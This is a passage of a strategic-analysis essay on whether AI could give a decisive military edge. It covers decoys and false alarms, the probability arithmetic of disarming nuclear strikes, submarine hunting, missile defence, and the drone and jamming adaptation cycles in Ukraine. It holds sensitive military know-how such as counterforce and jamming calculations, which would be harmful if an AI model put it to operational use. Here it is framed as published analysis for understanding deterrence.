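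A hider can make the typical search harder by crowding decoys together. Geist and Blumenthal wrote seven years ago that existing systems worked fairly well with little clutter but got worse quickly in harder conditions, though they gave no figures. By contrast, *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defence paper, describes AI as excellent at picking out objects in heavy clutter but easy to fool.

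RAND's better argument is that if a decoy and a launcher produce identical readings on every sensor, even a superintelligent AI can't tell them apart from those readings. The finder has to observe something else, such as the fuel trucks that visit only real launchers, and the hider can then send trucks to the decoys too.

### Nine launchers and fifty false alarms

Rare targets are hard to pick out even without deliberate deception. Suppose an area contains 1,000 possible launchers, and only ten are real. A detector that finds 90% of the real launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects will flag nine launchers and about 50 other objects, so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct.

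A second sensor with the same accuracy can check each alarm. If its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's, about eight launchers and two or three false alarms remain. But the hider can add 100 decoys that trigger both sensors as often as real launchers do, with the results shown in the table.

| Detector | Share of alarms that are real, no decoys | Share with 100 good decoys |
|---|---|---|
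| One sensor, wrongly flags 5% of ordinary objects | 15% | 6% |
| One sensor, wrongly flags 1% of ordinary objects | 48% | 8% |
| Two sensors, each wrongly flags 5% | 77% | 9% |

The attacker could bomb everything that the first detector flags. Hitting nine launchers this way takes about 59 strikes without decoys and about 149 with them. American forces averaged 340 strikes a day in the first weeks against Iran, so they could sustain this with cheap bombs, though not for long with cruise missiles that take years to replace. One launcher would still escape, which matters much more if it carries a nuclear missile.

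Decoys cancel most of the benefit of cutting the detector's false alarm rate from 5% to 1%. But a model that learns to recognise the decoys immediately raises the share of alarms triggered by real launchers from 8% to 48%. A small lead in image recognition could therefore have a large effect if it is enough to tell decoys from launchers. The side hiding the launchers may not notice until it starts losing them, but it can then change the decoys or keep the launchers under bridges for longer, which means firing less often.

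## Whether AI could expose nuclear submarines and mobile missiles

A hidden launcher that can damage an airfield with a conventional missile can destroy a city with a nuclear one. A country with hidden nuclear missiles can therefore deter an enemy from conquering it even after losing every battle. Conventional superiority doesn't lead to domination unless the stronger side can also remove its enemy's nuclear weapons.

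Weaker states plan to use nuclear weapons against conventional attacks they could not otherwise stop. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, note that Pakistan openly intends to use nuclear weapons against an overwhelming Indian invasion. NATO had a similar plan for much of the Cold War, when it thought the Soviet bloc's conventional forces were too strong to stop.

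Daryl Press gives three reasons why attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons, which strategists call "counterforce", is difficult in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023). The weapons are small enough to hide, even a few that survive can do catastrophic damage, and missile defences let some missiles through. Experts disagree about how likely retaliation has to be to deter an attack. Optimists think a small chance of losing a couple of cities would deter almost anyone, while pessimists want near certainty because deterrence also has to work against a desperate leader in the middle of a war. According to Press, almost every nuclear-armed state has sided with the pessimists when designing its own forces.

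Missiles can survive an attack by being shielded or hidden. A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that can withstand all but a very close nuclear explosion. A mobile launcher is a truck that moves between hiding places, as Iraq's Scud launchers did in 1991. A ballistic missile submarine hides underwater and can hit targets thousands of miles away.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If a country has N weapons and an attack destroys each one independently with probability p, the chance that none survives is p^N.

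| Weapons | Attack destroys each with 90% probability | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 400 | Practically zero | 2% | 67% |

Improving the success rate against each weapon from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of complete success against 100 weapons from 37% to 90%. In the first-strike formula described earlier, with a launch cost of 10 and retaliation damage of 1,000, the same improvement lowers the smallest prize that would justify an attack from about 1,760 to 116.

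Raising p from 99% to 99.9% takes more than a small edge, because the attacker has to cut its failures from one in 100 to one in 1,000. If it cuts them by only 10%, p rises to 99.1% and the chance of complete success rises from 37% to 40%.

Small arsenals are much more exposed than large ones. To have a 90% chance of destroying every weapon, an attacker needs about a 97.4% chance of destroying each one if there are four, but 99.9% if there are 100. A country with four missile submarines may be even more exposed, since some of them will be in port, where satellites can see them.

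The formula also assumes that each weapon survives or is lost independently of the others, which may be badly wrong. Suppose four submarines share a pump that makes a distinctive sound, and there is a 90% chance that the enemy has learned to recognise it. If recognising the sound is enough to find and sink them all, the chance of losing all four is 90%, rather than the 66% the formula gives. If 100 weapons share a weakness, the chance of losing all of them can be as high as the chance of losing one.

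Using several kinds of weapon reduces this danger. If the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying all the silos, a 90% chance of destroying all the mobile launchers and a 90% chance of destroying all the submarines, and these chances are independent, it has only a 73% chance of destroying everything. Hunting down launchers or submarines may also take long enough to warn the crews in the silos.

Shared failures can hurt the attacker too. If there is a 10% chance that its plan contains a mistake that ruins the whole attack, its chance of success can't exceed 90%, however accurate its missiles are.

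### The new accuracy and its critics

Silos have lost more of their protection than other nuclear forces have. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, in which Keir Lieber and Daryl Press summarize their own research.

One analysis concludes that a plausible strike could destroy 200 silos. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target, firing one at each silo leaves about 20 intact. Firing two per silo destroys 99% of them, but has only a 13% chance of destroying all 200. Firing three raises that chance to 82%, but requires 600 warheads. With the 1985 warheads, three per silo would have left about 150 silos intact.

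"Fratricide", in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next, used to limit planners to at most two missile warheads per target. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that accuracy has largely solved this problem. Their reasoning, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*, is that an accurate warhead either destroys the silo, so the next one isn't needed, or fails on the way, so it doesn't explode near the target and interfere with the next one.

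More accurate missiles can also use less powerful warheads. A warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so a missile that lands half as far from its target needs only an eighth of the power. Less powerful warheads can explode high enough to create little fallout and still destroy a silo. Such an attack would kill far fewer civilians, so a government might be more willing to launch it.

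The main weakness in these calculations is that the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so a country that detects the launch can fire its own missiles before then. The calculations also treat warhead failures as independent. If a faulty part causes many of the failures, sending a third warhead with the same part adds little.

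The target country can also build more silos. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which favours a larger American arsenal, reports that the United States has about 1,660 deployed strategic warheads. It thinks they probably can't cover all the new targets created by China's nuclear expansion and underground construction. If the United States aimed three warheads at each silo, every 100 new silos would take up 300 warheads, even if China left some empty.

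Lieber and Press are less certain about mobile forces. They modelled how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads but, as Ludvik points out, they concede in a footnote that the result doesn't apply to countries as large as Russia or China. North Korea can also hide its launchers at its missile bases. CSIS describes bases in narrow mountain valleys, almost all with underground shelters for the launchers.

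A mobile launcher can drive away after it is found. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within ten kilometres after 15 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If a nuclear warhead wrecks launchers within three kilometres, the attacker needs at least 12 warheads to cover that area. After five minutes the area is only a ninth as large, and two or three warheads might be enough. Roads and mountains would shrink the search area, but it would still grow roughly with the square of the elapsed time, so faster tracking would greatly reduce the number of warheads needed. As with conventional strikes, AI could shorten the time taken to decide on a strike but not the attacking missile's flight time.

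The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also concludes that the United States and others are increasingly able to attack mobile missiles. But Lieber and Press grant that many countries could greatly improve their forces' chances of survival, given enough time and motivation. The accuracy figures are therefore good evidence about fixed silos that don't launch their missiles, but much weaker evidence about a whole nuclear arsenal.

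### When the United States followed Soviet submarines

Critics have challenged the submarine part of the argument most directly. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) is a published exchange with Lieber and Press in which two critics object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for doubting that American missile submarines would survive. Ludvik notes that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data about Soviet submarines.

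That history is still a serious warning. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that forces many analysts considered safe were far more vulnerable than they believed. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, summarises the American methods that Long and Green describe. The United States listened for Soviet submarines with underwater microphones on the seabed and behind ships, while the Navy and the National Security Agency intercepted signals. It later used satellites and drones to track mobile missiles.

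According to the Belfer Center summary, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". The Soviet Union often didn't know how exposed it was. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because an enemy's breakthrough can turn a country's safest weapons into its most vulnerable ones without any sign of the change.

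Ross expects defenders of the older view to object to how often Long and Green write "likely" and "could have". Trailing a submarine in peacetime is also easier than sinking every Soviet submarine within minutes of an order. Even if the US Navy could have sunk them all that quickly in 1985, its own submarine missiles would have missed most Soviet silos. A large edge against Soviet submarines therefore didn't give the United States a way to disarm the whole Soviet arsenal.

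The edge also depended on Soviet behaviour. *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), a blog post that quotes a book on the subject, gives three conditions: the submarines had to remain noisy and keep patrolling the open sea, and their crews had to remain unaware of how often the Americans followed them. The Soviet Union later moved many of its missile submarines into "bastions", seas near its own coast that its ships and aircraft could defend. Russia has also built quieter submarines. In 2021, an American general described its newest attack submarines as nearly as quiet as American ones.

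The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt other submarines. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025). Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the advantage in quietness that it had over the Soviet Navy.

### Why the ocean is still a good hiding place

Stefanick expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain able to retaliate for at least another 20 years. Much of his argument is about how hard it is to search a very large area for something that moves.

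A hunter who sweeps the ocean in strips will eventually cover the position of a submarine that stays still, but a moving submarine can enter a strip the hunter has already searched. If one full sweep of the area takes time T, the chance of finding a randomly moving submarine within time t is about 1 − e^(−t/T). This is 63% after one full sweep, 95% after three, and 99% after about 4.6.

For example, suppose an attacker sends 50 hunters into an area of 20 million square kilometres. Each travels at 20 kilometres an hour and detects everything within ten kilometres on either side. Together they need about 42 days to sweep the area once and about 125 days to have a 95% chance of finding any given submarine. If ten submarines are hiding there, the chance of finding all ten in 125 days is about 60%, and the hunters have to keep following each one they find until they find the last.

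A sensor that works ten times as far away would cut the search from 125 days to less than two weeks, which would be a serious threat. But a 10% longer range would save only about 11 days. This part of the problem has no threshold, so a small improvement in the sensor shortens the search only slightly.

Quieter submarines can offset gains in sensor range. Hunters mostly use passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound. In the simplest model, sound weakens with the square of distance, so cutting a submarine's sound power to a quarter halves the distance at which a hunter can hear it. According to Stefanick, passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking despite better sonar and software. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine even collided in the Atlantic.

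Active sonar can find a quiet submarine by sending out a pulse of sound and detecting the echo, but the submarine's crew can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the faint surface disturbance a submarine makes, but Stefanick finds no evidence that they can reliably track a submarine that stays deep and moves slowly.

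False alarms are another problem. A sensor network may classify millions of signals an hour as submarine or noise. If it classifies one million an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in every 100,000, it produces 240 false alarms a day. Software then links detections into tracks, and false alarms can form convincing tracks of submarines that don't exist. Above a certain density of false alarms, which depends on the system, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power.

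This last result means that a smarter program can't always extract the answer from the same data. But if better software lets the attacker reject enough false alarms to bring their density below the critical level, tracking may start to work quite suddenly. The defender can then add decoys that sound like submarines to push the density back up.

Geography favors American submarines. Cote (2019) writes that undersea geography is, "to some degree", destiny. American submarines can reach the open Atlantic and Pacific directly, but Russian and Chinese submarines first have to pass sensors operated by American allies, so they mostly stay in protected waters near home.

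A submarine hunting in a bastion can itself be found. Suppose an American submarine needs ten days on average to find a Russian missile submarine, while Russian seabed sensors need five days on average to find the American one. If both searches are random, the American submarine has a one in three chance of finding its target before it is found. If six American submarines each hunted a different missile submarine, the chance that all six would find their targets before being found would be only about 0.1%. Even if AI made the American submarines' searches ten times faster and did nothing for the Russian sensors, that chance would rise to only about 33%.

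Stefanick describes further ways to protect a missile submarine if a hunter gets past its other defenses. The submarine can pass over friendly sensors so that they detect anything following it. Crews can also inspect the hull for tracking devices before a patrol. Underwater drones might try to follow the submarine, but they usually lack the endurance and risk revealing themselves when they report its position.

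A weak point in his case is that he expects sensors and signal processing to improve at a similar pace on both sides, which people who believe in a decisive AI lead deny. If one side advances much faster, his arguments about noise, area and false alarms still apply, but the slower side might not develop the new sensors and decoys in time.

### What AI might add

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI imagine that, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. Sensing would then make a century's worth of ordinary progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines makes its first deployment. The science would already be fifty years ahead of where planners would normally have expected it to be when that submarine retires.

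The difficulty in the example is real, because a navy can install new detection software in a few months but uses the same hull for decades. But the calculation assumes that undersea sensing can keep improving for a century without reaching a physical limit, and that quieting and decoys don't improve just as quickly. A hundred years of normal progress might also bring only modest gains in detection range, as the shrinking range of passive sonar suggests. Pruet and colleagues use the calculation to explain why the question matters, and they avoid predicting dates.

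In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes the stronger claim that superintelligence would be decisive even against a nuclear deterrent. In support, he forecasts that better sensors and analysis would locate mobile launchers and even the quietest current submarines. He also forecasts that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip behind enemy lines to find and sabotage nuclear weapons, and that robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

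Accurate warheads, radar satellites, underwater microphones and missile interceptors already exist, and AI helps to sort sensor data. But nobody has publicly demonstrated a way to track all of a major power's submarines across an open ocean. Press thinks quantum sensors, which use the behaviour of single atoms or particles to make very precise measurements, might help. He reports that even sceptics expect relatively mature ones in about a decade.

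Swarms of mouse-sized saboteurs are much further away. A 20-gram flying drone that is half battery by weight could store about 2.5 watt-hours with a good modern battery, enough to fly for 50 minutes if it uses three watts. Someone would have to release the drones close to their targets, and the drones would have to get through doors and damage a weapon without alerting anyone. This part of the claim depends on a better power source, which a superintelligence might invent.

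### Missile defence and nuclear command

Missile defence could make an imperfect first strike more attractive. Suppose a strike destroys 99% of 100 weapons, and a defence then stops 90% of any single-warhead missiles that survive. The chance that no warhead lands is about 90%, the same as if the strike alone had destroyed 99.9%. Press thinks better defences could "mop up" the few survivors. He cites a new American naval radar that is 35 times as sensitive as its predecessor. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, the new radar can detect the same target from about 2.4 times as far away.

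Even a single surviving submarine would be much harder to defend against. If it carries 48 warheads, a defence with a 90% chance of stopping each one has less than a 1% chance of stopping them all. With a 99% chance of stopping each one, it has only a 62% chance. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. That was an excellent result against conventional weapons, but it means about three got through, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities.

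Thousands of interceptors per missile would help only if they didn't all fail for the same reason. If each has an independent 50% chance of hitting, ten interceptors stop a warhead 99.9% of the time. But all ten may miss if they can't distinguish the warhead from a decoy. Press himself doesn't expect impenetrable defences.

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to fire. This would be the most extreme kind of shared weakness, because a single success could disable every submarine, silo and launcher at once. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could create new threats to command systems by helping attackers get past cyber defences. A missile in flight is harder to hack. American nuclear missiles generally don't accept outside signals after launch, partly to keep hackers out. An expert told Press he wished America's enemies would let their missiles take updates in flight, because "we'd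 be in there in a minute".

A government can also prepare for the loss of its command system by letting commanders fire without further orders. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, the "dead hand", for the same purpose. Rendall and colleagues think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such arrangements would restore the threat of retaliation but leave fewer people able to stop a mistaken launch.

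### Why even a small edge is dangerous

A leader who believes the attack will work still can't rehearse all of it. To be 95% confident that an attack destroys at least 99.9% of its targets, an attacker would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Some parts can be tested in peacetime. Press describes how the United States watched Soviet patrols for years and used them to practise tracking. But an attacker can't learn from exercises whether hundreds of weapons will arrive on time, or what the enemy's crews will do when the first one explodes.

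The enemy may also have countermeasures that nobody has seen. Press thinks AI will help searchers more than hiders, but points readers to *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book by Edward Geist, a proponent of the "fog of war machine". Fearon thinks even superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures. Neither side can settle the debate with public evidence, and an attacker who guesses wrong might lose its largest cities.

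This uncertainty should make leaders cautious, and so far it may have done so. Ludvik notes that none of the past crises between a small nuclear power and a much stronger one ended in a disarming strike. He mainly credits the weaker side's conventional forces, along with alliances, norms and geography. But these crises are limited evidence of what the stronger side would do if it thought it could find every weapon.

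The weaker side may view the same odds differently. Suppose better sensors raise an attacker's chance of destroying each of the weaker side's 100 weapons from 95% to 99%. The chance of destroying all of them rises from under 1% to 37%. A cautious attacker would still not strike, because it would probably suffer retaliation. But the defender would have a more than one-in-three chance of losing its entire deterrent if attacked, and might not trust the attacker to be cautious. It might also overestimate the attacker's edge, since neither side will reveal how well it can track the other.

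The defender could respond by adopting launch on warning, firing as soon as its sensors indicate an attack and before any warheads land. This protects the silos but leaves only minutes to discover a false alarm. If the policy carried a hypothetical 1% risk of a mistaken launch each year, the risk over ten years would be about 10%. The potential attacker would face this danger too, even if it never intended to strike.

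A conventional war would make the problem worse. American submarines hunting Chinese attack submarines might also threaten Chinese missile submarines, and China couldn't be sure this was unintentional. The Carnegie Endowment sees a similar danger on land, where new American capabilities against North Korea's mobile nuclear weapons would probably make relations with China less stable.

Press thinks a country can still protect its deterrent by combining mobile weapons with hardened ones, without launch on warning or a huge build-up. This seems right for a rich country with enough time. But new submarines and launchers take years to build, and a government that believes its rival is only months from a breakthrough can switch to launch on warning in a day.

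## Drones and countermeasures in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Both armies in Ukraine change their drones within weeks, while nuclear forces take years to change. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, each side has repeatedly fielded a weapon that worked very well until the other side adapted. An adaptation cycle is the time from first facing a new enemy weapon or tactic to fielding a response. If AI shortened one side's cycle, that side might stay ahead without having a much better weapon.

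### Satellite-guided weapons and jamming

Ukraine's most accurate early weapons were American and steered by GPS. Kyiv Post, relaying a *New York Times* account of a classified report, gives figures for nearly 3,000 Excalibur artillery shells that Ukrainian crews fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The share that hit their targets fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August, and the cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. Ukrainian analysts blamed Russian jamming, which either drowns out the satellites' signals or replaces them with false ones.

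The fall may have been somewhat less steep. The Washington Post, which obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments in 2024, notes that crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and that nobody observed where many of them landed. Some foreign shells that don't rely on GPS also became less effective, for unknown reasons. Kyiv Post suggests that crews may have skipped programming steps or entered the wrong target height. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the hit rate fell ninefold but the cost per hit rose only sixfold. Jamming is still the most likely main cause, because other GPS-guided weapons had problems in the same months.

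In February 2023, Ukraine began using JDAMs, kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones. Within weeks, some were missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a version more resistant to jamming in May. Russia then stepped up its jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. The original edge therefore lasted a few weeks, the repair took about three months, and Russia needed about two months to respond to the new version. Even so, the hit rate was above 60% for much of the year.

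A moderate loss of accuracy can eliminate most hits. According to the US Air Force, half of all JDAMs land within five metres of the target with GPS and within 30 metres without it. If half of the bombs land within c metres of the target and misses follow a bell curve in every direction, a bomb's chance of landing within r metres is 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²). If a bomb must land within ten metres to destroy a bunker, losing GPS lowers its chance of doing so from 94% to 7%. For trucks that a bomb can destroy from 30 metres away, the chance falls only from almost 100% to 50%.

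Ukraine adapted too. Its crews used drones to destroy known jammers before firing HIMARS rockets, and its commanders asked for older, unguided cluster rockets, which can't be jammed because they receive no signal. Some guided weapons kept working. Nearly 90% of the small GBU-39 bombs that Ukraine dropped from aircraft hit their targets, and British Storm Shadow missiles could navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map. But Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that worked in 2024 to lose their effectiveness within a year.

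Russia also had to protect its Shahed drones from jamming. These are Iranian-designed aircraft that fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on impact. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on interviews with 38 soldiers, developers and officials, reports that Russia fitted the drones with antennas that filter out jamming. In 2023 these antennas often had four to six channels. Most now have at least 12, which makes the drones much harder to jam.

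### From radio to cable

The most common drone at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles. Most depend on a radio link, so a jammer that breaks the link usually stops the drone. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"* quotes an earlier RUSI estimate that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every ten kilometres of front, and that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month.

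The cheapest answer was to change frequency. According to Molloy, FPV drones in 2023 mainly used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. Over the next two years, their frequencies spread across the range from 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Many drones also switched from analogue video, which the enemy could watch on a portable receiver, to digital links that hop between frequencies.

This was a much bigger problem for the jammers than for the drones, because a jammer's power is divided across all the frequencies it covers. Suppose each of the two old bands was 25 megahertz wide. A 20-watt jammer covering both would put 0.4 watts on each megahertz. A 50-watt jammer covering everything from 300 to 1,200 megahertz would put less than 0.06 watts on each, about a seventh as much. Molloy reports that 20 watts could be enough in 2022 and 2023, but that by 2026 anything below about 50 watts per channel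 was often not worth using. Some manufacturers now build jammers that detect a drone's frequency and attack only that one, which needs far less power.

Neither side kept an edge in radios for long. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimated in 2024 that a radio in Ukraine lasted about three months before it needed reprogramming or replacing. He also thought a new weapon was at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared.

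Russia then found a way to control drones without radio. On 7 March 2024, the Ukrainian electronic warfare expert Serhiy Beskrestnov reported that Russian FPV drones were trailing a thin optical fibre that carried the pilot's commands and the video. Jammers can't affect a signal inside a cable. According to Molloy, Ukrainians reproduced the system a week later.

Ukraine copied Russia's cable-guided drone in a week but still needed many months to produce large numbers, so Russia's lead lasted longer than a week. A Ukrainian developer told Molloy that his company had built one in 2022, before Russia used them, and that the cable cost $1,000 for 500 metres. At that price, 20 kilometres of cable would have cost $40,000. Production on a useful scale began only in 2024 and 2025, with spools from China, which also supplied Russia.

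Russia benefited from this delay. It used cable-guided drones to attack Ukrainian supply routes during the fighting in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in December 2025 that a concentration of these drones had allowed Russia to capture the town of Siversk, according to RBC-Ukraine. The drones' typical range reached 15 to 25 kilometres by January 2026 and later increased.

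Two years after fibre-optic drones appeared, nobody had a good electronic defence against them, so soldiers used nets and shotguns. The spool is heavy, the cable catches on trees, and the drones have to slow down in woods, which makes them easier to shoot. Russia still lost its lead, because Ukraine built the same weapon.

### Guidance in the last seconds

Another answer to jamming is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. The pilot picks a target while the link still works, and the software keeps that patch of the image centred until the drone hits the target. Grossman and Goldman call this "pixel lock" and note that expensive weapons have used it since the 1970s. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2024 talk, Scharre describes watching a Ukrainian developer, "essentially a guy in his garage", demonstrate it successfully on a range. The program used no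 sophisticated machine learning.

Whether locking on to a target helps depends on how far away the jamming starts. A small trench jammer reaches about 300 metres, which an FPV drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds. The camera can probably see a vehicle from that distance, so the pilot can lock on before losing the link. A larger jammer with a three-kilometre reach breaks the link three minutes before impact, when a truck may be only a few pixels wide, and a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels two kilometres in that time.

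Grossman and Goldman write that Ukraine's drones defeated Russian jamming by using AI guidance in the final approach, but they don't give a hit rate. Molloy calls such guidance "immature and unreliable at scale" and thinks it may mature within one to five years. Both sides have fielded small numbers of these drones, so neither seems to have had a long monopoly on them.

Independently measured hit rates for software that guides a drone after jamming breaks its link don't seem to be public, and good demonstrations are a poor substitute, as American missile tests before Vietnam showed. But the possible gain is large. If every drone with a working link hits its target, jamming breaks the link in 70% of final approaches, and the software still hits in half of those cases, the share of drones that hit rises from 30% to 65%. Smoke or camouflage that hides the target from the drone would reduce the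 gain.

### Drones against drones

Ukraine was also the first to use drones on a large scale to hunt other drones. In February 2024, a Ukrainian unit used an FPV drone to destroy a fixed-wing drone for the first time, according to Molloy. Ukraine then developed separate interceptors for slow reconnaissance drones and for faster Shaheds. Russia built its own interceptors, which made it harder for Ukraine to keep reconnaissance drones in the air.

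Ukraine at first relied on jamming and mobile gun teams to stop Russia's Shahed drones. In July 2025, FDD, a Washington think tank, told a US government commission that Russia had adapted its Shaheds to these defences and that a higher share of them was getting through (FDD, 2025). Ukraine responded by making far more interceptors. By 2026 these accounted for about a third of the Russian aerial targets Ukraine shot down, according to one of its drone brigades. The overall interception rate for drones passed 90% in March and reached 92% in May.

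Even small improvements in interception matter at these rates. Russia launched 999 drones in its largest attack, on 24 March 2026. If Ukraine stops 90% of such a wave, about 100 get through, and if it reaches its target of 95%, about 50 do. Russia can cancel that improvement by launching twice as many drones, but each Shahed costs $35,000 to $45,000, while an interceptor costs $1,000 to $5,000. Even if Ukraine needed five of the most expensive interceptors for each Shahed, it would spend less than Russia.

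The interceptors aren't very useful alone. Their pilots need radar to find a target in darkness or fog, and the drone and radar crews have to train together. One soldier told Molloy that all the manufacturers were working on fully autonomous interceptors but none had succeeded yet.

| Weapon | First to field it | How long the edge lasted | What reduced it | How quickly the other side copied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
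| GPS-guided Excalibur shells | Ukraine, with American shells | About seven months | Probably jamming | Russia jammed them instead |
| JDAM bombs | Ukraine, February 2023 | Weeks, then about two months after an upgrade | Jamming | Russia jammed them instead |
| FPV drones on new frequencies | Both sides, repeatedly | About three months per radio | Retuned and more powerful jammers | Continuously |
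| Cable-guided drones | Russia, March 2024 | A week for the idea, many months for large numbers | Copying, more than any defence | A week for the first copies |
| Machine-vision guidance | Unclear | Unclear | Unreliability and moving targets | Both have small numbers |
| Interceptor drones | Ukraine, February 2024 | Still effective in mid-2026 | Larger waves of Shaheds | Russia has its own, date unclear |

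### How fast is fast enough

Suppose one side fields an improved weapon every T weeks, and the enemy's adaptation cycle, the time it takes to counter each one, is L weeks. The first side then has an uncountered weapon for a fraction L/T of the time, or all of the time if T is no longer than L. If L is six weeks and T is 12, it has an uncountered weapon half the time. If it cuts T to six weeks, it always has one, because each new weapon arrives just as the enemy counters the last.

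Fielding a new weapon every six weeks instead of every 12 deprives the enemy of its breaks. On the slower schedule, the enemy has six weeks out of every 12 in which it can counter every weapon it faces, and it can use them to move supplies, rest its troops or attack. On the faster schedule, it always faces one uncountered weapon. Fielding a weapon every three weeks raises that number to two.

This threshold is weaker than the one in a duel between equal forces, since the share rises steadily until T equals L and then stops rising. It also depends on improvements arriving at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, an average of T weeks apart, some come close together and others after long gaps, and the share is 1 − e^(−L/T).

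The basic model also assumes that the whole army gets a new weapon on the first day. In practice, a few units use it first, and the enemy starts working on a countermeasure while factories are still making more. If it takes four weeks to equip the army and the enemy needs six to respond, the fully equipped army has only two weeks before the enemy can counter the weapon.

| Time between improvements | Share of time with an uncountered weapon, regular arrivals | The same, random arrivals | Share with a widespread uncountered weapon, regular arrivals and a four-week rollout |
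|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| 6 weeks | 100% | 63% | 33% |
| 3 weeks | 100% | 86% | 67% |
| 2 weeks | 100% | 95% | 100% |

If rollout takes longer than the enemy takes to adapt, the last column falls to zero, however often the side invents something new. Cutting rollout from four weeks to two doubles each weapon's useful life from two weeks to four, so an army with plenty of inventions may gain more from speeding up production than from speeding up design.

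Real figures are too rough to show which side of the threshold Ukraine is on. Molloy reports that major changes to long-range drones take four to six weeks. If L is Patt's two weeks and T is five weeks, Ukraine has an uncountered long-range drone 40% of the time. If L is closer to his three months for radios, Ukraine always has one. Some countermeasures also work against many weapons at once. A wall of nets stops old and new drones alike, so ten new radios may give no advantage against it.

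The enemy is also fielding new weapons. Suppose each side introduces an improvement at random times, on average every six weeks, and needs six weeks to counter each of the other's. Each side is then the only one with an uncountered weapon 23% of the time. If one side introduces improvements twice as often, its share of the time rises to 32% and the other side's falls to 9%. That is a real advantage, but both sides still have an uncountered weapon more than half of the time, and for a small part of the time neither does.

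The share of time that a side holds an edge is the wrong measure for a weapon that needs to work only once. On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service launched FPV drones from trucks it had hidden near air bases deep inside Russia. Molloy reports that the operation destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft and cites a NATO estimate that it destroyed 34% of Russia's long-range missile carriers. The preparations took about 18 months, and by the model's measure Ukraine had this edge for almost none of that time. Russia couldn't easily replace the aircraft, even though it could guard its bases better afterwards.

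### What AI has done to the cycle

The AI in Ukrainian drones is mostly modest. Besides pixel lock, some drones compare the ground below with stored photographs to navigate without satellites, and software keeps an aircraft stable when the pilot's commands arrive late over a mobile network. Scharre said in 2024 that AI on the battlefield was several years behind the state of the art. A lead of a few months in the best models therefore could not explain much of what had happened in the war by then.

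Software shortens some parts of the countermeasure cycle. An army can send its drones a new list of frequencies without building new hardware. It can also retrain an image-recognition program on video from recent missions to recognize the enemy's latest camouflage. This could be a large advantage for the side with more footage and better labels, but there is little public evidence so far of how much it has improved hit rates. Programs can also test thousands of flight paths in simulation, though the results are reliable only if the simulation models enemy jamming accurately.

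Sharing what one unit learns may be as useful as inventing something new. One officer told Molloy that changes came weekly and that lessons from one unit had to spread quickly to the others. Ukraine's lead in combining battlefield information is as much organisational as technological. Its Delta network puts reports from many sensors and weapons into one live picture, and the US Army Secretary testified in May 2026 that the American military had not achieved this, according to the Strategic Studies Institute.

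Other parts of the cycle remain slow. Ukraine still depends almost completely on China for the magnets, motors and processors in its drones. Factories have to wind kilometres of cable onto spools, and pilots need practice. Molloy recommends that Australia plan for tactical changes every day, hardware and software upgrades every six weeks, and a complete renewal every six months. If a six-week upgrade includes one week of programming, making the programming instant would still leave five weeks of other work.

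An army that can copy a drone in a week may need more than a year to copy the organisation that uses it well. Ukraine created a separate military branch for drones in June 2024, and Russia created its own 17 months later. The US Air Force's slow response to Topgun also suggests that military institutions can be slow to copy each other.

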